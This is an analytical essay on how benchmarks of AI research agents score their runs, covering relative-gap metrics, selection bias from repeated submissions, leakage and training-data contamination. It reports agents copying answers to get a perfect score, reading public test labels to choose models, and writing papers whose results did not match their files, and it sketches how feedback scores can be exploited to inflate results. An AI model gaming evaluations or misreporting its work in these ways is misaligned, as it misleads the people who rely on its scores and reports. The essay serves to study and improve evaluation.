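This comparison can't show that agents are better at inventing methods than at reproducing them, because the two conditions differ in more than the instructions. An agent free to choose its method can pick one that finishes in four hours, while one told to follow the paper may run out of time on a slower method that it understands well.

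DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced no result on 29 tasks when it had to follow the paper, compared with one when it didn't. When it did produce a result, it came within 5% on 21 of 61 tasks with the paper and 29 of 89 without it, or about a third in both cases. This suggests that most of the drop came from failing to finish, although the paper may also have made its results less accurate if the tasks it finished were the easier ones.

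The threshold also applies only to the score. An agent could simplify the paper's method considerably and still succeed by scoring within 5% of the published result, so the 30 and 21 are not counts of faithful reproductions.

These runs were also meant to show that the published scores are attainable targets. At least one of the two models fell no more than 5% short of the target on 35 of the 90 tasks, and both did so on 16. On those 16, the relative gaps clustered tightly around zero, with a median of −0.0026, and the team concludes that the targets are well calibrated. But this group excludes large shortfalls by definition. The absence of large gains is more informative, because faithful runs would probably have overshot if the evaluator had been too lenient or the target too low.

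Neither model got within 5% on the other 55 tasks. The team attributes most of the unsuccessful runs to too little computing or time and to agents simplifying the method, not to faults in the packages. This is plausible because the team had inspected the packages. Still, a low score under the normal rules is harder to interpret on a task that no reproduction run came close to solving. Running the original code with the original amount of computing would settle many of these cases.

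### The cancer-gene task

The task from Su and colleagues' paper is a good test of the argument about core tasks because it is scored on identifying cancer genes and not on interpretability, which the paper's title also mentions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a relative gap of 0.177 on this task.

The agent reached this result with familiar techniques. Su and colleagues had used a transformer, a type of neural network, to learn from the biological networks. The agent used ChebNet, an established kind of graph neural network that combines information from a gene's wider neighbourhood. Developing this approach raised the relative gap from −0.017 to 0.125. The agent then trained versions with different neighbourhood sizes, depths and random starting points, and averaged their predictions. It also retrained the models on the validation labels, which it had first used to decide when to stop training.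 These steps added most of the remaining 0.05.

*NatureBench* classes the run as a genuine success without a new method, which is fair. The agent recognised the structure of the problem, chose a suitable type of model and trained it carefully. A biologist would learn nothing new from the run about how to recognise a cancer gene, beyond the ranking itself.

Researchers in this field often expect a method to explain its predictions. Chatzianastasis, Vazirgiannis and Zhang (2023), in *Explainable Multilayer Graph Neural Network for cancer gene prediction*, criticise earlier methods for doing this poorly. They add that models trained on different biological networks often give different or even opposite predictions, which makes them hard to trust. A laboratory choosing which gene to study next would want to know why a model ranked a gene highly and whether the reason makes biological sense.

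The agent had no incentive to make its result explainable, the quality that the paper's title puts first. An average over many networks is, if anything, harder to explain than a single model, so the steps that raised the score may have made the result less useful in that respect, though nobody measured this. The score supports the claim that the agent ranked the hidden genes better than the published method by one standard measure, but not the broader claim that it produced a better method for identifying cancer genes.

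### How the agents reached the published result

The cancer-gene run was one of about 290 successful runs among the 900 that the *NatureBench* team analysed in detail. The team compared each agent's method with the one in the source paper and sorted the successful runs by what had made them work:

| Main reason for success | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|
| Recasting the problem as ordinary supervised prediction | 45.5% |
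| Optimisation and tuning | 17.6% |
| Engineering of the overall pipeline | 11.0% |
| Pretraining or larger models | 8.6% |
| A method aligned with the source paper's | 9.0% |
| An alternative based on reasoning about the science | 8.3% |

In supervised prediction, a model learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. This category and the next three in the table make up the 82.7% of successes that the team attributes to generic engineering. About 24 of the 900 runs used an alternative based on scientific reasoning, the category closest to the everyday idea of discovery. These shares are approximate because assigning each run to a single category requires judgement, and a careful engineer may also reason about the science.

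NatureBench says that its protocol separates genuine algorithmic progress from engineering optimisation and shortcuts. The validity judge is meant to remove shortcuts, but the match rate gives a well-tuned standard model the same credit as a new scientific idea. The team could tell the two apart only by reviewing the runs afterwards. The score mostly measures how well an agent can do machine-learning engineering on unfamiliar scientific data, which is a valuable ability.

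Some of this arguably still counts as discovery. Most of the source papers adapted existing methods to new problems, and journals published them as scientific contributions. If a human team gets credit for finding that a known type of network works well on a new kind of data, it seems unfair to dismiss an agent for doing the same without seeing the paper.

The weakness of this argument is that the human team did more than choose the network. They also identified a problem worth solving, decided how to measure success, assembled suitable data and showed other researchers why the result mattered. In NatureBench, the agent receives the problem, the measure and the data in the task description, and its score doesn't depend on showing why the result matters. Its success is therefore comparable to one stage of the human project. That stage may be enough for someone who mainly wants better predictions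 on a fixed problem, but it leaves out much of the work that matters for judging whether agents can do science.

The team attributes 45.1% of the runs that fell short or had no valid score to choosing the wrong method, and only 3.1% to misunderstanding the task. The low rate of misunderstanding is unsurprising, because the task description states the problem, the metrics and the answer format. For the same reason, that rate doesn't show whether an agent would have found the right problem in a messy scientific question.

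Two failed runs illustrate the more common difficulties. In one, GPT-5.5 worked on 19 prediction problems about human DNA. The source paper's model, Nucleotide Transformer, had learned general patterns from a large body of DNA before it was applied to the individual problems. GPT-5.5 instead built a sophisticated system around separate models trained from scratch, without that earlier training. Its results improved steadily but levelled off 14% short of the published result.

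On the reaction-prediction task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose a more promising approach but ran short of time. It trained a model to translate the text notation for the starting chemicals into the notation for the product. With simple decoding, which picks the most likely next symbol at each step, the model's accuracy was 13.7%. Beam search, which keeps several candidate answers open, raised it to 58.5%. The relative gap was (0.585 − 0.908) ÷ 0.908, or about −0.36. The baseline of 0.887 came from the same general type of model, which suggests the approach could have worked with more training.

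Agents matched the published result in 37.7% of runs where their method belonged to the same broad family as the paper's, and in 29.6% of the others. The team takes this as evidence that methods close to a task's scientific structure tend to work better. The difference may also arise because some tasks are easier and have an obvious method, which both the researchers and the agents choose.

### Leaving the experiment to the agent

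Other benchmarks keep the parts of research that a core task removes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the NatureBench team, ask agents in *FIRE-Bench* to rediscover a published finding by designing their own experiment. Their main set has 30 papers on language model behaviour from three leading machine-learning conferences.

The benchmark's makers also have to decide what is central to each paper. A language model arranges the paper as a tree, with the overall research question at the root, narrower questions below it, and individual experiments at the ends of the branches. The makers choose an experiment behind one of the main figures or tables and give the agent the broader question one level above it. They also tell the agent which datasets and evaluation criteria to use, but not the original experiment's design or conclusions.

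In one task, the agent investigates how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published result is a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the information is at the beginning or end. To reproduce this result, the agent has to decide which positions to compare, run the tests and describe the pattern.

A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into individual claims and compares them. If an agent makes four claims, and two of them match two of the paper's three claims, its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.57. Wang, Bai and colleagues compared this automated scoring with human judgements on a third of the cases, and it reached an F1 of 0.89.

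The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100 in runs made mostly in August 2025. Codex with GPT-5 averaged 41.9. Both models are now well over a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the pattern of errors is still informative. Most errors were in planning the research or drawing conclusions, and fewer were in writing or running the code.

The clearest failure was on a task about racial bias in medical predictions. The original researchers removed every indication of race from patients' notes, added back a single racial label, and compared the model's predictions for otherwise identical notes. All four agents skipped the removal step and inserted labels into notes that still contained other clues about race, so they couldn't isolate the label's effect. Two of them scored zero in every run. A benchmark that supplied the prepared notes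 and asked only for a prediction would not have revealed this mistake.

Rediscovery tests can penalize an agent for finding something true that the paper didn't report. Wang, Bai and colleagues checked the agents' unmatched claims and classed only 4.5 to 10.9% of them, depending on the agent, as plausible alternatives. Most of the rest contradicted the paper or were irrelevant to the question. The benchmark is therefore unlikely to be missing many good discoveries. However, the check assumes the paper is correct, so a claim that contradicted a mistaken paper would count as an error.

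FIRE-Bench also covers only part of each paper, since it tests one finding per paper and chooses papers whose experiments take few resources to run. An agent has to design a comparison and interpret it but, unlike in NatureBench, doesn't have to build anything that performs better than an existing method. Scores on the two benchmarks could easily differ, and neither benchmark can replace the other.

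*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) covers a wider range of choices by comparing 456 agent runs with the human work behind 152 conference papers at several stages of the research. The agents often failed to recover the researchers' key decisions. This does not necessarily mean that the agents did poor research, because two good researchers could make different decisions from the same starting point.

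### Open questions, judged by the people who had answered them

The most open-ended test of this kind gives the agent a research question and no target. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent then wrote its own paper on each question, and one of the original authors reviewed it like a conference submission.

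One question was how language models take on personas and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and access to GPUs and the open web. It did all the engineering, including literature searches, hundreds of experiments and repairs to its computing environment.

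The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the agents' initial ideas sensible and similar to their own early approaches, but problems arose later. Within 14 hours, the agent working on the second question had rejected all six approaches it considered, using small or artificial tests, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

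These failures occurred in work that NatureBench does for the agent. In a core task, the data and metric are fixed, and the scoring service reports after every submission how far the agent's score is from the target. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide which data would settle the question and whether their answer was good enough. Many critical reviews from AI tools raised several of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient tool.

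Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw most of the same problems, which makes a fault in the original scaffold a less likely explanation. Two research questions are still a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and after months on the same questions they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged them to present failed attempts as negative results.

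The gap between engineering and research judgement is still large in these two cases, and it is consistent with the planning errors in FIRE-Bench. It is a specific reason not to extrapolate from a NatureBench score to research where nobody has defined the problem in advance. Stronger models may have narrowed the gap since, but we could not tell that from a higher match rate on NatureBench.

Judging whole papers is also much less reliable than running an evaluator. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer-science papers. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave typical human submissions to a major conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the three agents' averages fell by between 0.4 and 0.9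 points. The team also inspected the papers themselves and found reported results that did not match the underlying files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. They judged none of the 117 papers to meet the standard of a leading conference.

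## Scoring against the published result, and the effect of repeated submissions

A program that compares two numbers is far more consistent than a reviewer, but someone still has to choose the scale for the comparison and the number to compare with. NatureBench's 90 tasks use 81 different main metrics, including accuracies, correlations and several kinds of error, so it puts results on a common scale by converting each one to a relative gap from the published result. It also lets an agent submit any number of times within four hours and keeps the best score. Both choices are convenient, but either can change whether an agent is counted as matching the published result on a task.

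### The relative gap

Each task consists of one or more instances, which are separate test sets with their own published scores. The median task has three instances and the largest has 19. For each instance, *NatureBench* defines the relative gap as

g = d × (m − s) ÷ |s|

where m is the agent's score on the instance's main metric, s is the published score, and d is +1 if higher scores are better or −1 if lower scores are better. The task's score is the average of g over its instances. An instance with no valid submission counts as −1, and so does a whole task without a valid score when the team averages over all tasks.

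Because scores are averaged, an agent can match the published result on a task while falling short on some of its instances, but a failed instance is very hard to make up for. On a task with four instances, an agent that fails one has to beat the published results on the other three by an average of 33% to bring the task's score back to zero. This is impossible if those three are accuracies with published values above 0.75, because accuracy cannot exceed 1.

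The threshold for surpassing a result is g above 0.1 on every task, but its difficulty depends heavily on the metric. On the reaction-prediction task, the published accuracy is 0.908. A perfect score would give a g of (1 − 0.908) ÷ 0.908, or 0.101, so an agent can surpass this result only by making fewer than about 12 mistakes in 10,000 reactions. No agent can meet the threshold if the published score is above 0.909 on a metric that can't exceed 1.

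*NatureBench* does not report how many tasks have such a ceiling. Some of the five relational-reasoning tasks may have one, since ten of the twelve models matched the published result on three of them and no model surpassed it on any of the five. But the same pattern would appear if the published methods were hard to beat by much.

The values of g are very different when the metric is an error. If the published error is 0.02 and the agent's is 0.20, then g = −(0.20 − 0.02) ÷ 0.02 = −9. An error of zero would give +1, and any error below 0.018 would count as surpassing the paper.

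| Metric | Published result | Agent's result | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.908 | 1.000 (perfect) | +0.101 |
| Accuracy | 0.908 | 0.000 (worst possible) | −1 |
| Error | 0.02 | 0.00 (perfect) | +1 |
| Error | 0.02 | 0.20 | −9 |

### Why the mean is misleading

Claude Opus 4.7 has a median g of −0.007 over the 90 tasks and a mean of −4.54. A few very large shortfalls account for the difference. They must come from error metrics, or from measures such as correlations that can go below zero, because a metric like accuracy, which is never negative and for which higher is better, can't produce a g below −1.

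*NatureBench* attributes the extreme values to published scores near the ceiling, saying that these leave a tiny denominator. This is right for an error close to zero, but an accuracy close to 1 gives a large denominator and leaves agents little room to beat the published score. *NatureBench* also reports an audit of every task with an extreme score, which found no faults. That is plausible, since the −9 above requires only a very good published result and a mediocre agent.

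Under this scale, a failed run can raise the mean. GPT-5.5 had valid scores on 76 tasks, with a mean of −3.14. The other 14 tasks, 13 of which the validity judge had rejected, entered the overall average at −1 each:

(76 × −3.14 + 14 × −1) ÷ 90 = −2.81

GPT-5.5 has a better mean score when its failures are included. An agent heading for a score of −9 would raise its mean by submitting nothing. The median falls, as it should, from +0.001 on the valid tasks to −0.055 on all tasks. Ranking the twelve models by mean would also put Claude Opus 4.6 first and Claude Opus 4.7 sixth, although Opus 4.7 matched the published result on ten more tasks.

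For these reasons, the team relies on the match and surpass rates, uses the median as a supporting figure, and reports the mean only for completeness. This is a good decision, but the rates treat a g of −0.001 and a g of −9 as the same failure. They also depend heavily on small differences around zero. The best models' medians are very close to zero, so a small bias in the scores could change many verdicts.

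### A scale based on the distance from perfection

Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, use a different scale for 20 tasks that they took from 17 machine-learning papers. Their normalised score is

NS = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) ÷ (φ(published) − φ(worst))

where "worst" is the lowest valid score that any agent's run got on the task. The worst run therefore scores 0 and the published result scores 1. The function φ is a logarithm of the distance from a perfect score:

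φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − perfect|

The score rises by one point each time the gap between the result and 1 shrinks tenfold, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 counts as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999. Failed runs count as 0.

If the worst run had an error of 0.40, the earlier example of an error of 0.20 against a published 0.02 gets a normalised score of 0.23 instead of −9. A failure can't raise an agent's average on this scale, because no valid run scores below 0. The normalised score also doesn't depend on whether a paper reports an accuracy or the corresponding error rate, which makes a large difference to g.

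Two results from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) illustrate this last point. The paper's own agent, run on the AIRS-Bench tasks, raised accuracy from a published 0.854 to 0.904 on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. It also cut the error from 0.033 to 0.023 on a test of predicting a property of molecules. The relative gaps would be 0.06 and 0.30, so by NatureBench's thresholds the agent matched one paper and surpassed the other. But the two results score similarly on the logarithmic scale, because the first removed 34% of the remaining mistakes and the second removed 30% of the remaining error.

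The worst run also sets the zero point of the normalised score, so one bad agent can change every other agent's score. On the reaction-prediction task, if the worst run had an accuracy of 0.50, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.585 would get a normalised score of 0.11. If an agent with an accuracy of 0.10 later joined, the same 0.585 would get 0.34. A perfect result makes the normalised score infinite. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw one perfect result, but their agent had got it by copying the answers. The logarithm also gives the most weight to the last fraction of a percent, where labelling mistakes in the dataset can easily decide the outcome.

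The AIRS-Bench scale is still better than the relative gap g for averaging over many tasks. On a single task, g is easier to understand if the reader knows the metric and the published value. Publishing the raw scores next to either scale would solve most of these difficulties.

### Errors in the published result

Both scales take the published result as given, and it can be too low or too high for several reasons.

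The simplest problem with scoring against a published result is that the result may be out of date. To set the targets for AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues started from public leaderboards, checked each number in the original paper, confirmed that the metric and data split matched, and replaced the result if they found a better one. They say that tracking the current best result is harder than ever because there are so many papers and no common place to record their results. The targets also stay fixed afterwards. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes them as the most recent public results when the benchmark was published.

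Even with these checks, some of the published results are weak targets. The result for the pronoun test comes from a 2020 paper that used the language model T5. One of the agents that beat it simply trained DeBERTa-v3, a newer network, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the agent and how much from the network. On a task of forecasting demand for shared rides, the published error of 1.185 comes from a general forecasting model that was not trained on that dataset. The agent reached 1.153 with a fairly ordinary network that it did train on the dataset, so the two results are not fully comparable.

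NatureBench takes each target from the source paper, and 28 of its 90 papers appeared in 2022 or 2023. An agent that beats a 2022 paper's result may still be behind the best method of 2026, despite the label "SOTA".

A published result may also be low because its authors were not trying to maximise it. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Lupidi and colleagues compared agents with a published score of 90.5%, which came from training a single standard model. The best agent reached 93.1% by combining two larger models, each trained on several portions of the data. The original researchers could probably have improved their score in the same way if it had been their main interest. A result may be low for the same reason when a method gives up a little accuracy to be faster or easier to interpret.

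Other flaws make the target too high. Researchers often try many versions of a method and publish the best one. If they chose it by its score on the test set, the published score includes some luck. If forty independent versions all have a true accuracy of 0.80, the best is expected to score about 0.827 on a test set of 1,000 items. An agent that submits an equally good method once would typically get a g of about −0.03 and count as having failed to match the paper.

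Leakage in the original study is more serious. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed leakage in science that uses machine learning. One of the most common forms they found, according to *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), was samples from the same source appearing in both the training and test data. A model trained on several scans of one patient can recognise that patient in the test data and repeat the diagnosis without having learned anything about the disease.

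Prasad and colleagues built an artificial version of this fault to test agents. In their data, each value to be predicted is the sum of a part that depends on the measured features, a fixed offset for the person or device it came from, and noise. The offset is unrelated to the features, so it can't be predicted for a new person. But when the same people appear in both the training and test data, a model can estimate each person's offset by averaging their training values. Its test error then falls almost to the level of the noise, but this improvement disappears when the model is applied to new people.

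How a leak in the original study affects a paper-based benchmark depends on where the leak is. If it is in the data split, the agent can benefit from it just as the researchers did. The comparison may then be fair, but neither score is good evidence about the scientific problem. If the researchers leaked test information through their own processing, for example by using the test labels to select features, the benchmark makers would normally withhold that processing as part of the method, and an honest agent would be compared with a score that no honest method can reach.

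NatureBench's reproduction runs provide some evidence against an inflated target on the 35 tasks where at least one agent came within 5% of the published result. On the other 55, an inflated target could still explain low scores, though limited computing power is probably a more common reason.

### Keeping the best of many submissions

After each submission, NatureBench returns a score computed on the real test set. Even if every submission is honest work, keeping the best one raises the final score, because a test score depends on both skill and luck.

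A method that gets 80% of items right in the long run might get 788 or 811 right on a particular test set of 1,000. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.0126. If an agent submits 258 different models, each with a true accuracy of 0.80 and independent errors, the average score is still about 0.80, but the best is expected to be about 0.835. If the published result is also 0.80, g rises from 0 to about 0.04 without any real improvement.

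| Test items | Submissions | Expected best score | g against a published 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.816 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.828 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 258 | 0.835 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 258 | about 0.905 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 258 | 0.811 | 0.01 |

Most of the gain from repeated submissions comes early, nearly half of it in the first six. The size of the test set affects the gain more than the number of submissions does. With only 100 test items, luck alone would be enough for the agent to score above the published result.

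Real submissions are correlated, which usually makes the effect smaller. An agent's successive models learn from the same data and tend to get the same items right and wrong. Their scores therefore share some luck, and picking the best score can't increase that shared part because it is the same for every submission. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the 258 submissions would add about 0.011 to the accuracy instead of 0.035, and g would be about 0.014.

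However, an agent that learns from its scores can gain more than one that only picks its best-scoring submission. If a test's 1,000 answers were coin flips, no method could really do better than 50%, but the best of 258 random submissions would score about 54 or 55%. An agent could also keep the submissions that scored above 50%, reverse those that scored below, and take a majority vote on each item. The combined answers would be expected to score about 66%, entirely because the agent used information from the earlier scores. An agent that honestly adds whatever seems to help to its final average of models is doing a mild version of the same thing.

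### Does honest iteration matter in practice?

GPT-5.5 made the 258 submissions in these examples on the task with 19 DNA-prediction problems. It began with simple models that counted short stretches of the sequence. It then added neural networks and rules for recognising particular sites, and made many adjustments to the cut-off scores for a "yes" prediction. Its g rose from −0.41 to −0.21 and then to −0.14 on attempt 220.

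This run qualifies the worked case. Most of the agent's improvement came from better methods, and its score was still not close to the published result after all those attempts. Selection probably added very little, because g averages over 19 separate test sets, which cancels out much of the luck. The cut-off adjustments probably introduced some bias, because the agent could try many slightly different values and keep whichever happened to suit the test items.

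*NatureBench* reviewed the tasks most at risk and concluded that frequent submission was overwhelmingly legitimate iteration, with the validity judge catching the rare exploit. But selection bias doesn't depend on whether the agents behave legitimately. In the worked case, all 258 models are properly trained and the judge would accept them, yet the reported accuracy is still 0.035 too high.

The bias is therefore unlikely to explain large successes. The cancer-gene run reached a g of 0.177 with only six submissions, far more than luck could add over that many attempts on a reasonably large test set. The bias matters much more for the match rate. GPT-5.5's median valid result was +0.001, so many of its tasks finished close to zero, where an extra 0.01 or 0.02 decides whether a task counts as a match. The agent can also stop as soon as a lucky submission scores above zero.

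Benchmark makers can introduce the same bias after the runs are over by counting only the best run. Lupidi and colleagues report that agents beat the published result on four of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks, but they count a task if at least one run beat it. They tested 14 agents with at least ten runs each, or about 140 runs per task. On the ride-sharing forecasting task, the best run beat the published result by only 2.7%, which could be partly luck with that many runs. Their average scores avoid this bias because they include every run.

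### Experiments that hold data back

Researchers can measure selection bias by choosing a submission on one set of data and scoring it on another. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did this with 30 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models. Their agent spends up to three days producing many candidate solutions and improving the promising ones. In the version they recommend, 80% of the labelled data is for training, 10% supplies the scores that guide the search, and the last 10% is for choosing the final solution. The agent never sees the labels in either of the smaller sets, and the competition's own test set is not used for training, search or selection.

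They compared this with the more common arrangement, in which agents divide the data themselves and report their own scores. Agents in the controlled version ranked higher among the human competitors, by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72 hours. In the more common arrangement, results stopped improving after the first day.

They conclude that the earlier trouble came mainly from noisy and inconsistent scoring, such as lucky data splits and bugs that produced perfect scores, rather than from overfitting. When the search scores came from a fixed, hidden set, solutions chosen by those scores did almost as well on the test set as solutions chosen on the untouched 10%. If the agent had been overfitting to the search set, the gap between the two should have grown over three days. They add that overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

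This is moderately reassuring for NatureBench, whose test sets are also fixed and hidden. But another comparison by Hambardzumyan and colleagues is closer to NatureBench's rule. Choosing the final solution by its score on the competition's test set would have raised the agent's rank by roughly four more percentile points. In earlier experiments that they cite, the same change increased the share of runs winning a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of such a gain is luck, but part is real, because the test score also helps identify solutions that are actually better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues treat choosing by test score as an ideal that no fair entrant could achieve, but it is the normal way to get a score on NatureBench.

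The no-signal task in *BAITBENCH* comes closest to isolating the effect of luck. Prasad and colleagues gave agents random features and coin-flip labels, along with a program that scored predictions on a public test set as often as the agents wanted. The researchers then rescored the final solutions on a hidden set. In the verdicts where an AI judge found no cheating, the median public accuracy was only half a percentage point above the hidden one. But the hidden score was lower in 69% of these cases, compared with about half expected if the agents had not selected for the public score. Many agents had also read the public labels to compare their candidate models, so the figure reflects direct use of the labels as well as resubmission. The test sets ranged from 20 to 20,000 items, and the gaps on the small ones were probably larger than the overall median.

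Repeated attempts can also produce real improvements. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They scored the programs by AUC, the chance that a late flight gets a higher predicted risk than a punctual one. Choosing whichever of three rule-abiding runs scored best on one set of 100,000 flights raised the AUC by 0.0081 on a million flights the agents never saw. Luck on the first set can't explain that gain, so some runs did produce better programs than others.

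Such an improvement is weak evidence of which agent is better. Scores from identical runs of one agent and model typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the six agent-model combinations spanned only 0.0095. In comparisons of three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take an estimated 39 to 113 runs of each. NatureBench's leaderboard covers many more tasks, which helps, but an agent's best submission from one run on a single task is still weak evidence of how well it would do on another run.

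When the programs were also scored on a million flights from the following year, only a third of their improvement over the starting program remained. The first set of unseen flights had come from the same year as the flights used to choose between versions. An untouched test set protects against selection on its own items, but it doesn't show that a method will work under new conditions, as a scientific method usually must.

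### Remedies

The cleanest remedy is to give feedback on one set of data and the final score on another. For NatureBench, the feedback could come from a portion of the training data, and the service could score the agent's chosen submission once on the paper's test set, which would keep the result comparable with the published number. This would leave less data for training, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues reserved 20% of their data and still outperformed the best competing agents. Some NatureBench tasks, including the cancer-gene one, already have a separate validation set that could be used for feedback.

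Splitting the test set itself would be harder. With 500 of the 1,000 items used for feedback and 500 for the final score, the final score in the worked case would be an unbiased 0.80 on average, but its standard deviation would rise from 0.0126 to 0.018. The published result also covers all 1,000 items, so the benchmark makers would have to recalculate it for the 500 in the final score, which they can do only if the original researchers released their predictions.

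Limiting the number of submissions only partly reduces the bias, because much of the gain in score comes from the first few. In the worked case, a limit of six would remove only about half of the bias. It would also hurt agents that use the service to find ordinary mistakes, such as a file in the wrong format. A separate check that reports format errors without a score would avoid this harm.

The service could also make its feedback less precise by rounding the scores, or by announcing a new best only if it beat the previous one by a clear margin, as Blum and Hardt proposed for competition leaderboards in 2015. This makes it harder to build up an answer from tiny changes in the score, but it doesn't protect the match rate if the best submission still counts. An agent whose method was slightly worse than the published one would eventually get a match, even if the service reported only "matched"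 or "not matched".

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a more elaborate solution, the reusable holdout. The service scores each submission twice, once on data the agent can see and once on the hidden set. If the two scores are close, it returns the visible score, which tells the agent almost nothing new about the hidden items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. For example, if a model scores 0.82 on the visible data and 0.81 on the hidden data, the service returns 0.82. If the hidden score were 0.70, the service would return something near 0.70, and the agent would learn that its improvement was not real.

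The noise and the threshold limit how much an agent can learn about the hidden items, so the same set can be used for many more submissions than usual. Each large difference the service reveals gives away some information, so the service has to stop after a certain number of them. The hidden set also has to be large enough that the added noise doesn't hide real improvements. A test set of 100 items, where selection does the most damage, would be too small for the method to work well.

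## Answers the model may remember from training

Hiding the test set and limiting feedback restrict what an agent can learn during a run, but not what its model already learned in training. The training data may have included the source paper or something based on it.

Switching off web search keeps a model from searching for answers online during the test, but the model can still use any answers it remembers from training, because they are already in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

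### What a model could have absorbed

A paper describes a method and reports results. Its authors often release their code, and sometimes the dataset with the test labels. Later papers may describe methods that work better on the same problem. How much it helps to remember each of these depends on the benchmark's design:

| What the model remembers | CORE-Bench: rerun the code | PaperBench: rebuild from the text | NatureBench: any method |
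|---|---|---|---|
| The method | Little help, since the agent has the code | Little, since the agent has the paper | A lot |
| The reported numbers | Can answer some questions without a run | Little, since the paper contains them | Little, since the feedback reveals the target |
| The code | Little | A lot | A lot |
| The test labels | Little | Little | Enough to solve the task outright |
| Later, better methods | None | Little, unless they come with code for the original | A lot, and can lift the score above the published result |

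NatureBench is the most exposed of the three to remembered answers because it withholds the most from the agent. Work published after the source paper is a particular problem. On a task from a 2022 paper, an agent could beat the published result by recalling a method that other researchers applied to the same data in 2024, and the result would look like a discovery.

Remembered labels would do the most damage, but they are probably the hardest material to memorise in bulk. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024), which introduces a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions, mentions that GPT-4's base model, the version before assistant training, could continue the "Titanic" dataset for several rows after seeing the first few. That dataset is a beginners' exercise, widely copied online. A model is much less likely to have memorised thousands of test items from a specialist biology dataset.

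If an agent typed out labels it remembered, its log would also show this, and NatureBench's validity judge checks for answers that did not come from a trained model. The log would not reveal that an agent had remembered a method, because using one looks like ordinary good work. Chan and colleagues concede that it is difficult to detect when an agent reuses high-level strategies.

### NatureBench's safeguards

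*NatureBench* uses papers from 2022 to 2025, partly because of the risk of contamination, which means test material appearing in training data. The four years supplied 11, 17, 28 and 34 tasks, respectively. The validity section of *NatureBench* acknowledges that the source data are public, but it relies on the judge and the ban on web search as safeguards and reports no test of what the models remember.

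Leaving a paper's identity and method out of the task package makes the paper harder for a model to recognize, but a model might still identify it from the dataset and metric, as a specialist often could.

In the team's analysis of successful runs, only 9.0%, or about 26 runs, used a method aligned with the source paper's. That share should be higher if agents often succeeded by recalling the paper's method. This indirect evidence is mildly reassuring about recall of the papers themselves, but it doesn't rule out recall of labels or later methods.

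A more direct check would be to give agents the source paper and let them use it however they liked. Any improvement over the normal runs would show roughly how much an agent could gain from remembering the paper's text. In NatureBench's reproduction runs, agents were told to follow the paper faithfully, which is a different test.

### Comparing papers from before and after the cutoff

Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. If remembered answers inflate the scores, a model should do better on papers published before its cutoff than on later ones. This comparison assumes that the stated cutoff is accurate and covers every stage of training, and that the two groups of papers are equally difficult. It also assumes that nothing from a paper was public before its publication date, although many papers appear as preprints months earlier.

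Even if all of this held, NatureBench would be too small for the comparison to reveal much. Suppose an agent matches about half of the published results, and we compare the 34 tasks from 2025 with the 56 earlier ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 34 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 56) ≈ 0.109

A difference in match rates has to be about 1.96 standard errors, or 21 percentage points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The true difference would have to be about 30 points for there to be an 80% chance of detecting it. Claude Opus 4.7 matched 43 results. If 31 of those were on the earlier tasks and 12 on the 2025 tasks, its match rates would be 55% and 35%, and the difference would not be significant. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points would require about 390 tasks in each group.

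Averaging over all twelve models would reduce the noise from individual runs, but not the chance that one year's papers happened to be easier. A model whose training data run past the end of 2025 also has no "after" group, so the comparison would be between papers that had more time to circulate and papers that had less.

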